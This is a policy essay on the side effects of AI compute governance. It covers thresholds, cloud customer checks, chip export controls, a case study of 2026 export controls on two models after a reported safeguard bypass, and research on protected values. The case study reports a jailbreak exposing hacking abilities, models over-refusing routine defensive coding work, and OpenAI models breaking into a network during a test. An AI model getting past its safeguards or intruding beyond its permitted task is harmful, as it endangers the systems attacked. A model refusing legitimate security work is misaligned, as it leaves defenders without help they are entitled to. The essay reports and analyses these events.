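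Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude guide to risk. More compute improves a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring more risk, but each link is imperfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and compute affected risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear model would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A measure like that can identify models worth examining, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which safeguards each one needs. Heim and Koessler therefore want the examination results, not the compute, to determine most safeguards. The EU takes a similar approach to online platforms, placing extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users.

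Their claim that the filter spares small developers depends on the price of computing. In 2024 they estimated that the final training run for a model at 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million in computing, and one at 10^26 about $70 million. Few university laboratories or start-ups could afford either. But the computing a dollar buys had been doubling about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost $1.9 million four years later. A start-up that crossed the European threshold would face the same systemic-risk duties as a large company, since the EU has no revenue test.

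Harm to competition depends heavily on what compliance costs such a company. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that disclosure should be cheap because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. This is plausible, but they inferred it rather than measured it, and it doesn't cover the tests that European developers must carry out. If compliance cost a flat $700,000, an invented figure, it would add 10% to the computing bill at the European threshold and 1% at the American one. Actual compliance bills from companies just above the threshold would be much better evidence of harm to competition than a count of models.

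In a report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute "should not be used alone". Image and language models need very different amounts of compute, better algorithms quickly make a fixed threshold obsolete, and compute doesn't indicate how many people will use a model. Most of these criticisms concern a threshold's failure to achieve its purpose. They are evidence of a side effect only when a harmless model exceeds the threshold and its developer has to bear the costs.

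The same report advises against tests based only on company size, because a small developer can build an influential model. California's law, signed three months later, combined a compute test with a revenue test. This exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, even those with a dangerous model.

Better algorithms are also a reason to lower the threshold, because a given amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. But cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they bring smaller companies above it.

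Some critics, including the computer scientist Sara Hooker, object to compute thresholds altogether. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) summarises her argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that thresholds ignore what people do with a model after training. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker gives too little weight to the limited role they propose for thresholds, which is only to start an investigation. Ansari also cites research on four ways a developer can stay below a threshold and still get a powerful model: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using more computation when people use the model.

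The last of these is the most serious problem. A reasoning model can work longer on a question, or try it many times, without any further training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in computation at the time of use is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual computation,

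24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8,

so it performs roughly like a model trained with 10^27, although its training compute is a tenth of the European threshold. Many methods stop improving the answers long before this point, and running a model this way is expensive. But an attacker might need it for only a few important tasks.

Ord's argument shows that a threshold can miss its target, but it is not evidence of harm to any other protected value. Such harm could arise if lawmakers tried to close the gap by counting computation at the time of use. That law would depend on what each customer did with a model, and Ansari warns that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs.

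## Monitoring and restricting computing power: effects on privacy, competition and research

A compute threshold has little effect unless officials can find out who has crossed it. They can require developers to report their training runs, require cloud companies to identify the customers who rent their chips, and control who may buy chips.

| Method | What officials learn or control | Values most at risk |
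|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers | How large a training run was and how the company tested the model | Commercial secrecy, security |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who rents computing, how they pay and where they log in | Privacy, free expression |
| Limits on chip sales | Who can build a large data centre | Competition, research |

Reports from developers are the least intrusive way to monitor computing power, but officials have to trust the developers' figures. Cloud companies can check those figures against their records of how many hours of chip time they sold, which chips they used, and how they connected those chips.

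### The side effects that supporters expect

Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute but warn that governments could use it to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". They discuss four side effects and suggest ways to limit them.

Monitoring computing power puts privacy at risk because people now do almost everything with computers, so records of their computing can reveal their health, politics or finances. Sastry and colleagues propose exempting consumer chips and checking only customers who directly buy large amounts of computing for AI. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. Future hardware might send a regulator only a yes or no on whether a training run followed the rules.

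A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude almost everyone. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of renting that much computing at $100 million or more, but their calculation is for a run one-fifth as large. They assume that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 990 × 10^12 operations a second at full speed and runs at 30% of that. The full amount would then take one chip

10^26 ÷ (990 × 10^12 × 0.3) ≈ 3.4 × 10^11 seconds,

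or about 94 million hours. At their price of $5.60 an hour, that comes to over $520 million. Heim and Koessler's estimate was only $70 million, so the answer depends heavily on the assumed price and efficiency. Sastry and colleagues thought that no start-up would operate at this scale, but xAI, founded in 2023, did so less than two years later.

Monitoring compute puts commercial secrets at risk, since developers increasingly hide how much they use. A rival who knew the figure could work out what it would cost to copy the model. A leak could also help dangerous capabilities spread, which would worsen the risk that monitoring is meant to reduce. The proposed safeguards are to ask for little information, send it through secure channels and limit who can read it.

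Restricting computing power could harm the economy because digital businesses have grown partly by not needing permission to use computers. A threshold that affects almost nobody today may cover much of the industry later. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review thresholds at least once a year and to reserve advance controls for disasters so large that nobody could pay for the damage afterwards.

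The last danger is concentrated power. A government that can switch off chips remotely could use this power against its critics, a company could lobby to have it used against rivals, and a hacker could seize control of it. Laws can guard against these abuses by limiting what regulators may demand, requiring public consultation before rules take effect, protecting whistleblowers, and providing for independent inspectors.

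Compute policy can also help research and competition, because governments can pay for computing that universities and small companies couldn't otherwise afford. An analyst who counted only the harms would make the mistake Rascoff and Revesz criticized.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers rent American servers for attacks and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. A 2023 presidential order added the concern that hackers might rent enough computing power to train AI models for their attacks.

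Cloud companies would have had three main duties.

1. Collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and internet addresses.
2. Work out which customers are foreign, verify their identities, and keep the records for two years after the account closes or was last used. For a corporate customer, this includes anyone who owns at least 25% of it.
3. Tell the Department when a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

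The Department left out national identification numbers because it thought companies could verify people without them. But the checks covered many more people than the large buyers that Sastry and colleagues had in mind. Hacking takes very little computing power, so a rule against it has to cover people who rent a single small server.

The third duty was narrower but vague. Officials planned to define the models it covered later, perhaps with a compute threshold. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out in *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) that the proposal counted disinformation and tricks to deceive people as cyber threats. Almost any model that writes text or makes images could help with those.

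The group supported the Department's goal but argued that the reports would force companies to break the law. The Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud companies from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised the same problem. The Department had written that its proposal did not conflict with any federal rules. Investigators could already get such records through legal process, so the dispute was about requiring companies to hand them over routinely.

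Americans would have lost some privacy too. The Department didn't require companies to verify Americans' identities, but a company can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone. A driving licence doesn't prove that someone is American, since foreign visitors can get one. The Center for Democracy & Technology expected many companies to ask for passports and keep copies in case of an audit, which could expose journalists and dissidents. The Center wanted companies to destroy the copies promptly.

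Monitoring people who rent servers can both protect and harm privacy. Catching more hackers protects the people whose health and financial records they steal. But the Global Network Initiative warned that hackers would attack the new stores of customer data. In Graham and Wiener's terms, this would be a risk transfer from the hackers' usual victims to people who rent servers. The Center for Democracy & Technology also predicted that some foreign customers would move to less secure providers abroad, where hackers could do more harm.

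Companies also objected. Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024) quotes Microsoft's complaint about "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". The proposal did let companies with a good programme for deterring abuse apply for an exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology favoured this route in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), but wanted minimum standards and a fair procedure before officials could revoke an exemption.

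### What the checks would cost a small provider

The Department estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because officials didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate is based on 25 affected companies and the high estimate on 1,837.

The details are more useful for judging the effect on competition. Checking one new foreign account takes about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39. A company also has to design its programme, update it and certify it every year, and the Department assumed that this takes the same number of hours whatever the company's size. If F is this fixed cost and n the number of new foreign accounts a year, then

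cost per account = $39 + F/n.

The Department's figures add up to an F of about $8,100 on the low estimate and $44,700 on the high one, excluding duties that concern foreign resellers and AI training.

| New foreign accounts a year | Cost per account, low estimate | Cost per account, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $120 | $486 |
| 1,000 | $47 | $84 |
| 10,000 | $40 | $43 |

A provider with 100 new accounts would pay three to eleven times as much per account as one with 10,000. This supports the claim that fixed costs favour large firms, but the result follows from the assumed hours, and a small company with one simple product might need far fewer. The estimates also count only staff time and leave out lost customers and any loss of privacy.

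According to i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), most of the trade group's members were small or medium-sized businesses, while the Department thought that four large providers dominated the market. Exempting small firms would have protected competition, but the Department refused because hackers could use those firms instead, which would undermine the rule's purpose. As a partial remedy, it would let resellers adopt their supplier's programme.

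All these figures are forecasts for a proposal, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI in January 2025.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Department published much broader controls, the AI Diffusion Framework, on 15 January 2025. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), the framework would have required a licence to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world and introduced the first export controls on model weights. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) describes the weight controls as covering selected closed models, so they did not target open-weight releases.

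According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the stated aim of the US framework for AI export controls was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted security conditions. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes the three tiers into which the framework sorted countries for this purpose.

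- The United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions.
- Most other countries faced caps. Ordinary buyers in each could import 50,000 advanced chips in total, or 100,000 if their government made an agreement with the United States. Companies that met strict security requirements could get up to 320,000.
- China, Russia and a few others could buy none.

A buyer in the middle tier could import up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, and these didn't count towards the national cap. Few university laboratories would need more than that. At 40% of full speed, 1,700 H100s would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than six months.

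Objections to the AI Diffusion Rule concerned competition and diplomacy more than research. Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs* reports that Oracle and Nvidia expected foreign buyers to turn to Chinese suppliers. Both companies stood to lose sales, but seven Republican senators predicted the same. An Oracle executive complained that the rule's middle tier grouped Israel with Yemen. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, allies and American AI companies argued that the rule could weaken competitiveness and innovation. Sastry and colleagues had warned a year earlier that denying chips to China would encourage it to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would eventually make compute harder to govern.

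On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Department announced that it would withdraw the framework and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites burdensome requirements and damage to relations with dozens of second-tier countries as the reasons.

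The withdrawn rule shows what the previous administration was willing to impose, and the objections show who expected to be harmed. But no company ever had to comply with the main requirements, so we can't tell from the framework's history whether buyers would have turned to Chinese chips or whether the caps would have kept chips from attackers. Some companies may have changed their plans between January and May, but attributing those changes to the framework would require ruling out other causes. The withdrawal itself is only weak evidence of harm, since a new administration was rejecting its predecessor's policy.

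### What replaced it

The Department took 18 months to issue a full replacement. In January 2026 it eased one control when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China with a case-by-case review. The conditions protected American buyers by limiting shipments to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. They also added monitoring by requiring exporters to identify their customers' remote users in certain countries, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains.

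A draft of a wider rule would have required buyers of medium-sized installations to disclose their business activities and accept inspections by American officials, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The Department dropped the draft before it became a formal proposal.

Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand fell in China while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. The controls had moved part of the demand abroad, and officials responded with more controls, much like the cascade that Wiener described in medicine.

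The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally ended the Diffusion Framework, which the bureau says "has never been enforced". Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide computing power above a set limit to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and almost 11 years to reach 10^26, so the rule covers customers with far less computing power than frontier developers.

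The rule also requires exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including for Chinese ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre in Brazil can't check this without asking all its large customers who owns them. Most of these customers are companies, so the main risk is that chip suppliers, as well as governments, could learn their commercial secrets.

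The new rule lacks one of Sastry and colleagues' safeguards, public consultation before a decision. The Department consulted the public before deciding on the 2024 cloud proposal, but this rule took effect on the day it was published, with comments due by January 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Department has legal authority for the whole rule, since the Department had previously advised that renting out computing was not an export. The rule does include another of the safeguards, an exemption for systems that only recommend products or content, because officials saw no comparable threat in them.

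### Evidence on competition and research

The November rule explicitly favours American companies. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient or its parent company is based in the United States and the supplier files reports. A Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for permission that an American rival in Malaysia doesn't need. The size of this advantage depends on how quickly officials grant licences. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight also expects immediate disruption for some chip designers in countries such as Israel. This too is a prediction, because the rule was barely two weeks old at the start of December.

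Training thresholds exempt small developers until they cross them, but the fixed costs then burden small developers more than large rivals. Observed effects of any of these rules are much harder to find than predicted ones. The clearest observed effect is the shift of chip demand to Southeast Asia, though the evidence that export controls caused it is mainly the timing. Open-weight releases have continued, but there could have been more of them without the rules. Kassianik and colleagues tested one open-weight model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, in July 2026, eleven months after the European duties began.

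Compute thresholds are more likely to harm university research indirectly, since almost no university trains models near them. Many researchers rely on open-weight models from large developers, who might publish fewer if each release brought new duties. None of the official documents or comments on these rules measures whether that has happened.

A better test would compare models just above and just below a threshold, before and after it took effect. If the duties discourage open-weight releases, the share of models with open weights should fall above the threshold and hold steady below it. A cluster of models just below the threshold would suggest that developers were limiting their training runs to avoid the duties. Both checks would need accurate figures for training compute, which many developers keep secret.

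## Case report: the June 2026 export controls on two AI models

The US Department of Commerce had controlled exports of AI chips for years. On 12 June 2026, it applied export controls to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. They wanted to prevent cyberattacks, but many of the objections came from cybersecurity professionals.

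### Eighteen days

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers have found a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Department restricts both models, and Anthropic takes them offline |
| 26 June | The Department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
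| 30 June | The Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed the first days from interviews with people on several sides. On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived just after 5 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models were offline.

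Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The 2024 proposal for identity checks on cloud customers had faced the same difficulty.

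The Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without public consultation. It had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Rozenshtein also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

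Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, in which Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the controls and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick lifted the controls entirely four days later.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

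Lutnick's first letter gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The fullest public version of the government's case came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks says in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) that a trusted partner had got past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5's hacking abilities, that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that officials then acted "reluctantly". A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that officials gave it no details in their first call (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

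The two sides also disagreed about what the bypass had exposed. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few simple software flaws. When it tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

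If attackers could already get this help elsewhere, blocking it in Fable 5 would prevent almost no attacks. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported answers added little danger. But because tests on simple flaws can't measure how much more capable a strong model is than a weak one, they are weaker evidence that the same bypass would have failed on harder problems that only Fable 5 could solve.

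Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's research because Anthropic asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concludes that the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive work, and that removing a model's ability to do such work would make it worse at repairing software.

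The government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic writes that the Center's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, but it is the company's summary of the researchers' view, and strong safeguards can still have a weakness.

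The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards also doesn't explain why officials restricted Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the bypass.

### What defenders lost

In an open letter dated 14 June, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, asked Lutnick to lift the controls. Published counts of the signatories differ, probably because people kept signing. Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* gives more than 50, SC Media more than 100, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* more than 120. Many experienced defenders evidently expected to be worse off under the controls, but the number of signatures matters little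 for the technical dispute, since Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed without reading the research.

The signatories argued that security teams need AI to find and fix flaws in new code and decades of old code before attackers find them, and that attackers could keep using other models. They put Chinese open-weight models only months behind the best American ones. CEPA, a policy institute, makes a similar point about governments, and counts at least four other countries with hacking abilities equal or close to America's.

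The letter's signatories called Anthropic's models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, yet complained of losing the best ones. These claims seem to conflict, because defenders lost little if other models are nearly as good, and attackers had more to gain from a bypass if Anthropic's are much better. Both claims can be true if the bypass was narrow, since defenders lost everything the two models could do, while an attacker using the bypass would have gained only a small part of that.

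Even so, the loss was limited. Fable 5 had been out for three days, and its safeguards were already blocking so much security work that the signatories described the safeguards as a source of humour. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. According to Techzine, some of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security programme, also kept an older model, Mythos Preview. But the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which had been due to join the programme, learned that it would get no access.

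Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government that defenders had little time to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of such models, and that the suspension left them even less (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). She also warned that a rule based on nationality would split security teams, which often include foreign staff. Rozenshtein saw the same danger inside Anthropic, where the rule could have shut out researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

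All of this describes a plausible harm but does not measure it. Neither the officials nor their critics said publicly how many attacks, if any, succeeded because defenders had lost the models, or how many the suspension prevented. Such a count would need to cover later months as well as June. Suppose, for example, that a team finds ten flaws a week with Mythos 5 and seven with the older model. Over 18 days without Mythos 5, it finds about eight fewer. If it finds those eight in July instead, the delay does damage only where an attacker found a flaw first, and the attack might come months later.

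According to Techzine's report, some Glasswing members kept a Mythos model and others apparently did not. A better test would be for Anthropic to compare how many flaws each group found and fixed before, during and after the suspension. The groups might differ in other ways, but a sharp drop only in the group that lost the model would be evidence of harm.

### The case for acting at once

Officials had good reasons to take the warning seriously. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so Amazon's chief executive was reporting a problem that could cost his company money. Anthropic had described the unrestricted model as too dangerous for general release. Anthropic had also just filed to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong commercial reason to keep Fable 5 online.

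The two possible mistakes were also unequal. A company can switch a model back on within hours, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Let p be the probability that the bypass is serious, H the extra damage attackers would then do each day, and L the daily loss from suspending the model. Suspension is better as long as

p × H > L.

If H is $1 billion and L is $20 million (both figures are invented), officials should suspend the model whenever p is above 2%. On the evening of 12 June, with a credible warning and no time for thorough tests, a reasonable official could easily have put p above 2%.

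The same calculation limits when a suspension is justified. As testing lowers p, the case for keeping the model offline weakens, so officials who act before investigating have to investigate quickly. H includes only damage that attackers couldn't do with another model, which is why Anthropic's comparison matters so much. L has to include attacks that succeed because defenders are working with weaker tools. If the suspension exposes enough systems to such attacks, keeping the model offline until officials are certain is riskier than restoring it.

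Some critics of the order accept much of this. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that the White House was right about the threat but would not rule it out. He expects that some company will one day call a dangerous model safe. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* reports that Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, supported treating such abilities as a national security matter but also warned against putting defenders at a disadvantage.

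The need for speed justifies acting on the first night more than it justifies the method officials chose. If the bypass was dangerous, an American criminal could have misused it too, yet the order allowed Americans to keep using the model. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. The emergency also didn't require officials to withhold a written explanation from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem.

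### Senator Warner's objection

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told CyberScoop that some such restrictions could be justified, but that officials should follow a transparent process with clear rules and consistent standards (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). In an August letter, which his office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), he and four other Democrats allowed that the security concerns may have been real. They argued that even a justified intervention does wider damage if nobody can predict the next one. A hospital or power company that might lose access to an American model overnight has a reason to build on a Chinese one instead.

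Their evidence that this was already happening is thin. They mention that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but share prices rise for many reasons.

The objection about equal treatment is better supported. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although it could find the same flaws, and Jassy had told the Treasury Secretary that he was worried about every leading model, not only Anthropic's. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked the Department in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Later that month the White House requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners.

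The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Warner suspected that the dispute had influenced the order. Sacks denied any connection. Published standards would have let outsiders judge, and would also have protected the officials if their reasons were sound.

### The new classifier

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a better safety classifier. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Suppose exactly 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent. Someone who tried 100 times would then succeed at least once with a probability of

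1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors accounts for signs of an attack.

But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic hasn't said how much more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations will never qualify for the less restricted model.

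Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests was one of the models that had found the same flaws. For the behaviour in Amazon's report, the classifier therefore seems to inconvenience honest programmers somewhat while withholding almost nothing from an attacker. It could still be worthwhile if the technique would have led to something more dangerous, and Anthropic may have thought a wider safety margin was worth accepting to get Fable 5 back.

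Moussouris also expects other American companies to make their models refuse more, so that officials don't single them out next. Warner and his colleagues describe a July case that fits her worry. OpenAI models broke into another company's network during a test, and that company turned to a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused too much of the work. The senators don't name the models that refused or link the refusals to the events of June. Students in the cyber-defence competition had run into similar refusals from models released in 2024, long before any export order.

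### Encryption and intrusion software

Moussouris compares the June controls with two earlier attempts to restrict dual-use software. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption that made data easy to steal. Exported browsers often used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 × 10^12 possible values. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can test them all in 18 minutes. The same search would take about 10^22 years for a 128-bit key.

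The weakness was therefore real, and it affected honest users with no connection to the enemies the rule targeted. Moussouris gives no figures for how much data thieves stole because of it.

The suspension of Fable 5 doesn't fit this history well. A browser with weak encryption stayed weak until its owner replaced it, while Anthropic could restore a model on its own servers for everyone at once. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) makes a similar distinction between software people can download and copy and a service they reach remotely. The risks also differ, because a model that finds flaws helps criminals break into computers, while strong encryption can help them hide but not break in.

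The classifier is a closer match because it left the public with a weaker product after the emergency ended. But Anthropic can retrain a classifier, and later reduced the number of interventions, whereas a browser company in the 1990s needed the government to change the law.

The second precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate their export controls. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the controls, in language so broad that it also covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. Someone who found a serious flaw might have needed an export licence before warning a colleague abroad. Moussouris, who helped to renegotiate the text over several years, describes licensing delays as a threat to defenders rather than a harm they suffered. The case is therefore good evidence that a rule against attackers can easily cover defenders, but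 weaker evidence of how much harm follows.

The negotiators exempted defensive activity, whoever carried it out. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June covered only named organisations, so a security firm that was not on the list could not use Mythos 5, even if it did the same work as one that was.

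## Surveys and user studies: what people will trade

Officials and company executives made the decisions about Fable 5, and most people who use AI had no say. Researchers can survey the public about which values they would give up for safety, and can run user studies to record how people react to a refusal. Researchers using either method have to account for people who say some values should not be traded at all.

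### Values that people refuse to trade

In law and policy, a protected value is something people should not give up lightly. Psychologists use the term more strictly. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines it as a value that resists trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. Someone who holds ancient forests as a protected value will say that no benefit could justify cutting one down.

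Baron and Spranca propose that protected values come from rules about actions more than from concern about results. If a rule forbids cutting down the forest, the forest's size hardly matters. They therefore expected people with these values to pay little attention to quantity, and many did say that the amount of harm made no difference.

In 1996, Lim and Baron asked students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States about 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. For each action, the students said whether they did not oppose it, would forbid it unless the benefits were great enough, or would forbid it whatever the circumstances. The last answer, which counts as a protected value, made up 54.5% of responses.

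Lim and Baron also asked whether an action was worse if twice as many people did it. Students said yes in 50% of cases where they would accept a trade-off and in 36% of cases where they held a protected value. The gap is modest but in the expected direction, and even students who would accept a trade-off often thought the number of people didn't matter. A later paper, *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, measured preferences in two ways and reproduced the earlier result with only one of them.

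Wiener's rule requires subtracting one harm from another, which is difficult when people give absolute answers. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people how much extra tax they would pay to keep their chatbot conversations private. If 999 say $50 and one says that no amount is too much, the average is infinite. Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that the calculation becomes impossible if someone else puts an infinite value on a competing good, such as safety from attack.

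### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

People may also resent anyone who makes the comparison. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) distinguish taboo trade-offs, which weigh a sacred value, such as a life, against money, from tragic trade-offs, which weigh one sacred value against another.

In the study, 228 people read a story about a hospital manager. In the taboo version, the manager could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or keep the money for equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, the manager had one liver for two sick boys. The table shows the participants' average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

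| What the manager did | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for the transplant | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Kept the money for the hospital | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Chose between two boys | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Even when the manager saved the boy, people were more outraged if the decision had taken a long time. When the choice was between two boys, they thought better of a manager who took longer to decide.

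Which trades people consider taboo depends on their politics. In another experiment, student activists judged the buying and selling of things such as votes, human organs and adoption rights. These trades angered liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered the libertarians, of whom there were only 12.

None of these experiments concerned AI, but they suggest that the wording of a question about an AI safety measure could change people's answers. For example, a pollster could give either of two partly true descriptions of Fable 5's original biology filter. One is that it withheld answers from patients to prevent deaths in an attack, which is a tragic trade-off. The other is that it withheld them so that a company could release its product earlier, which sounds much closer to a taboo trade-off.

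Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. By contrast, *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that people with strong protected values were immune to framing in choices about the environment, while people with few such values were easily swayed. Both findings could be right, because the second study described the same outcomes as gains or as losses, which is different from turning a question about money into one about lives.

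### How firm are the refusals?

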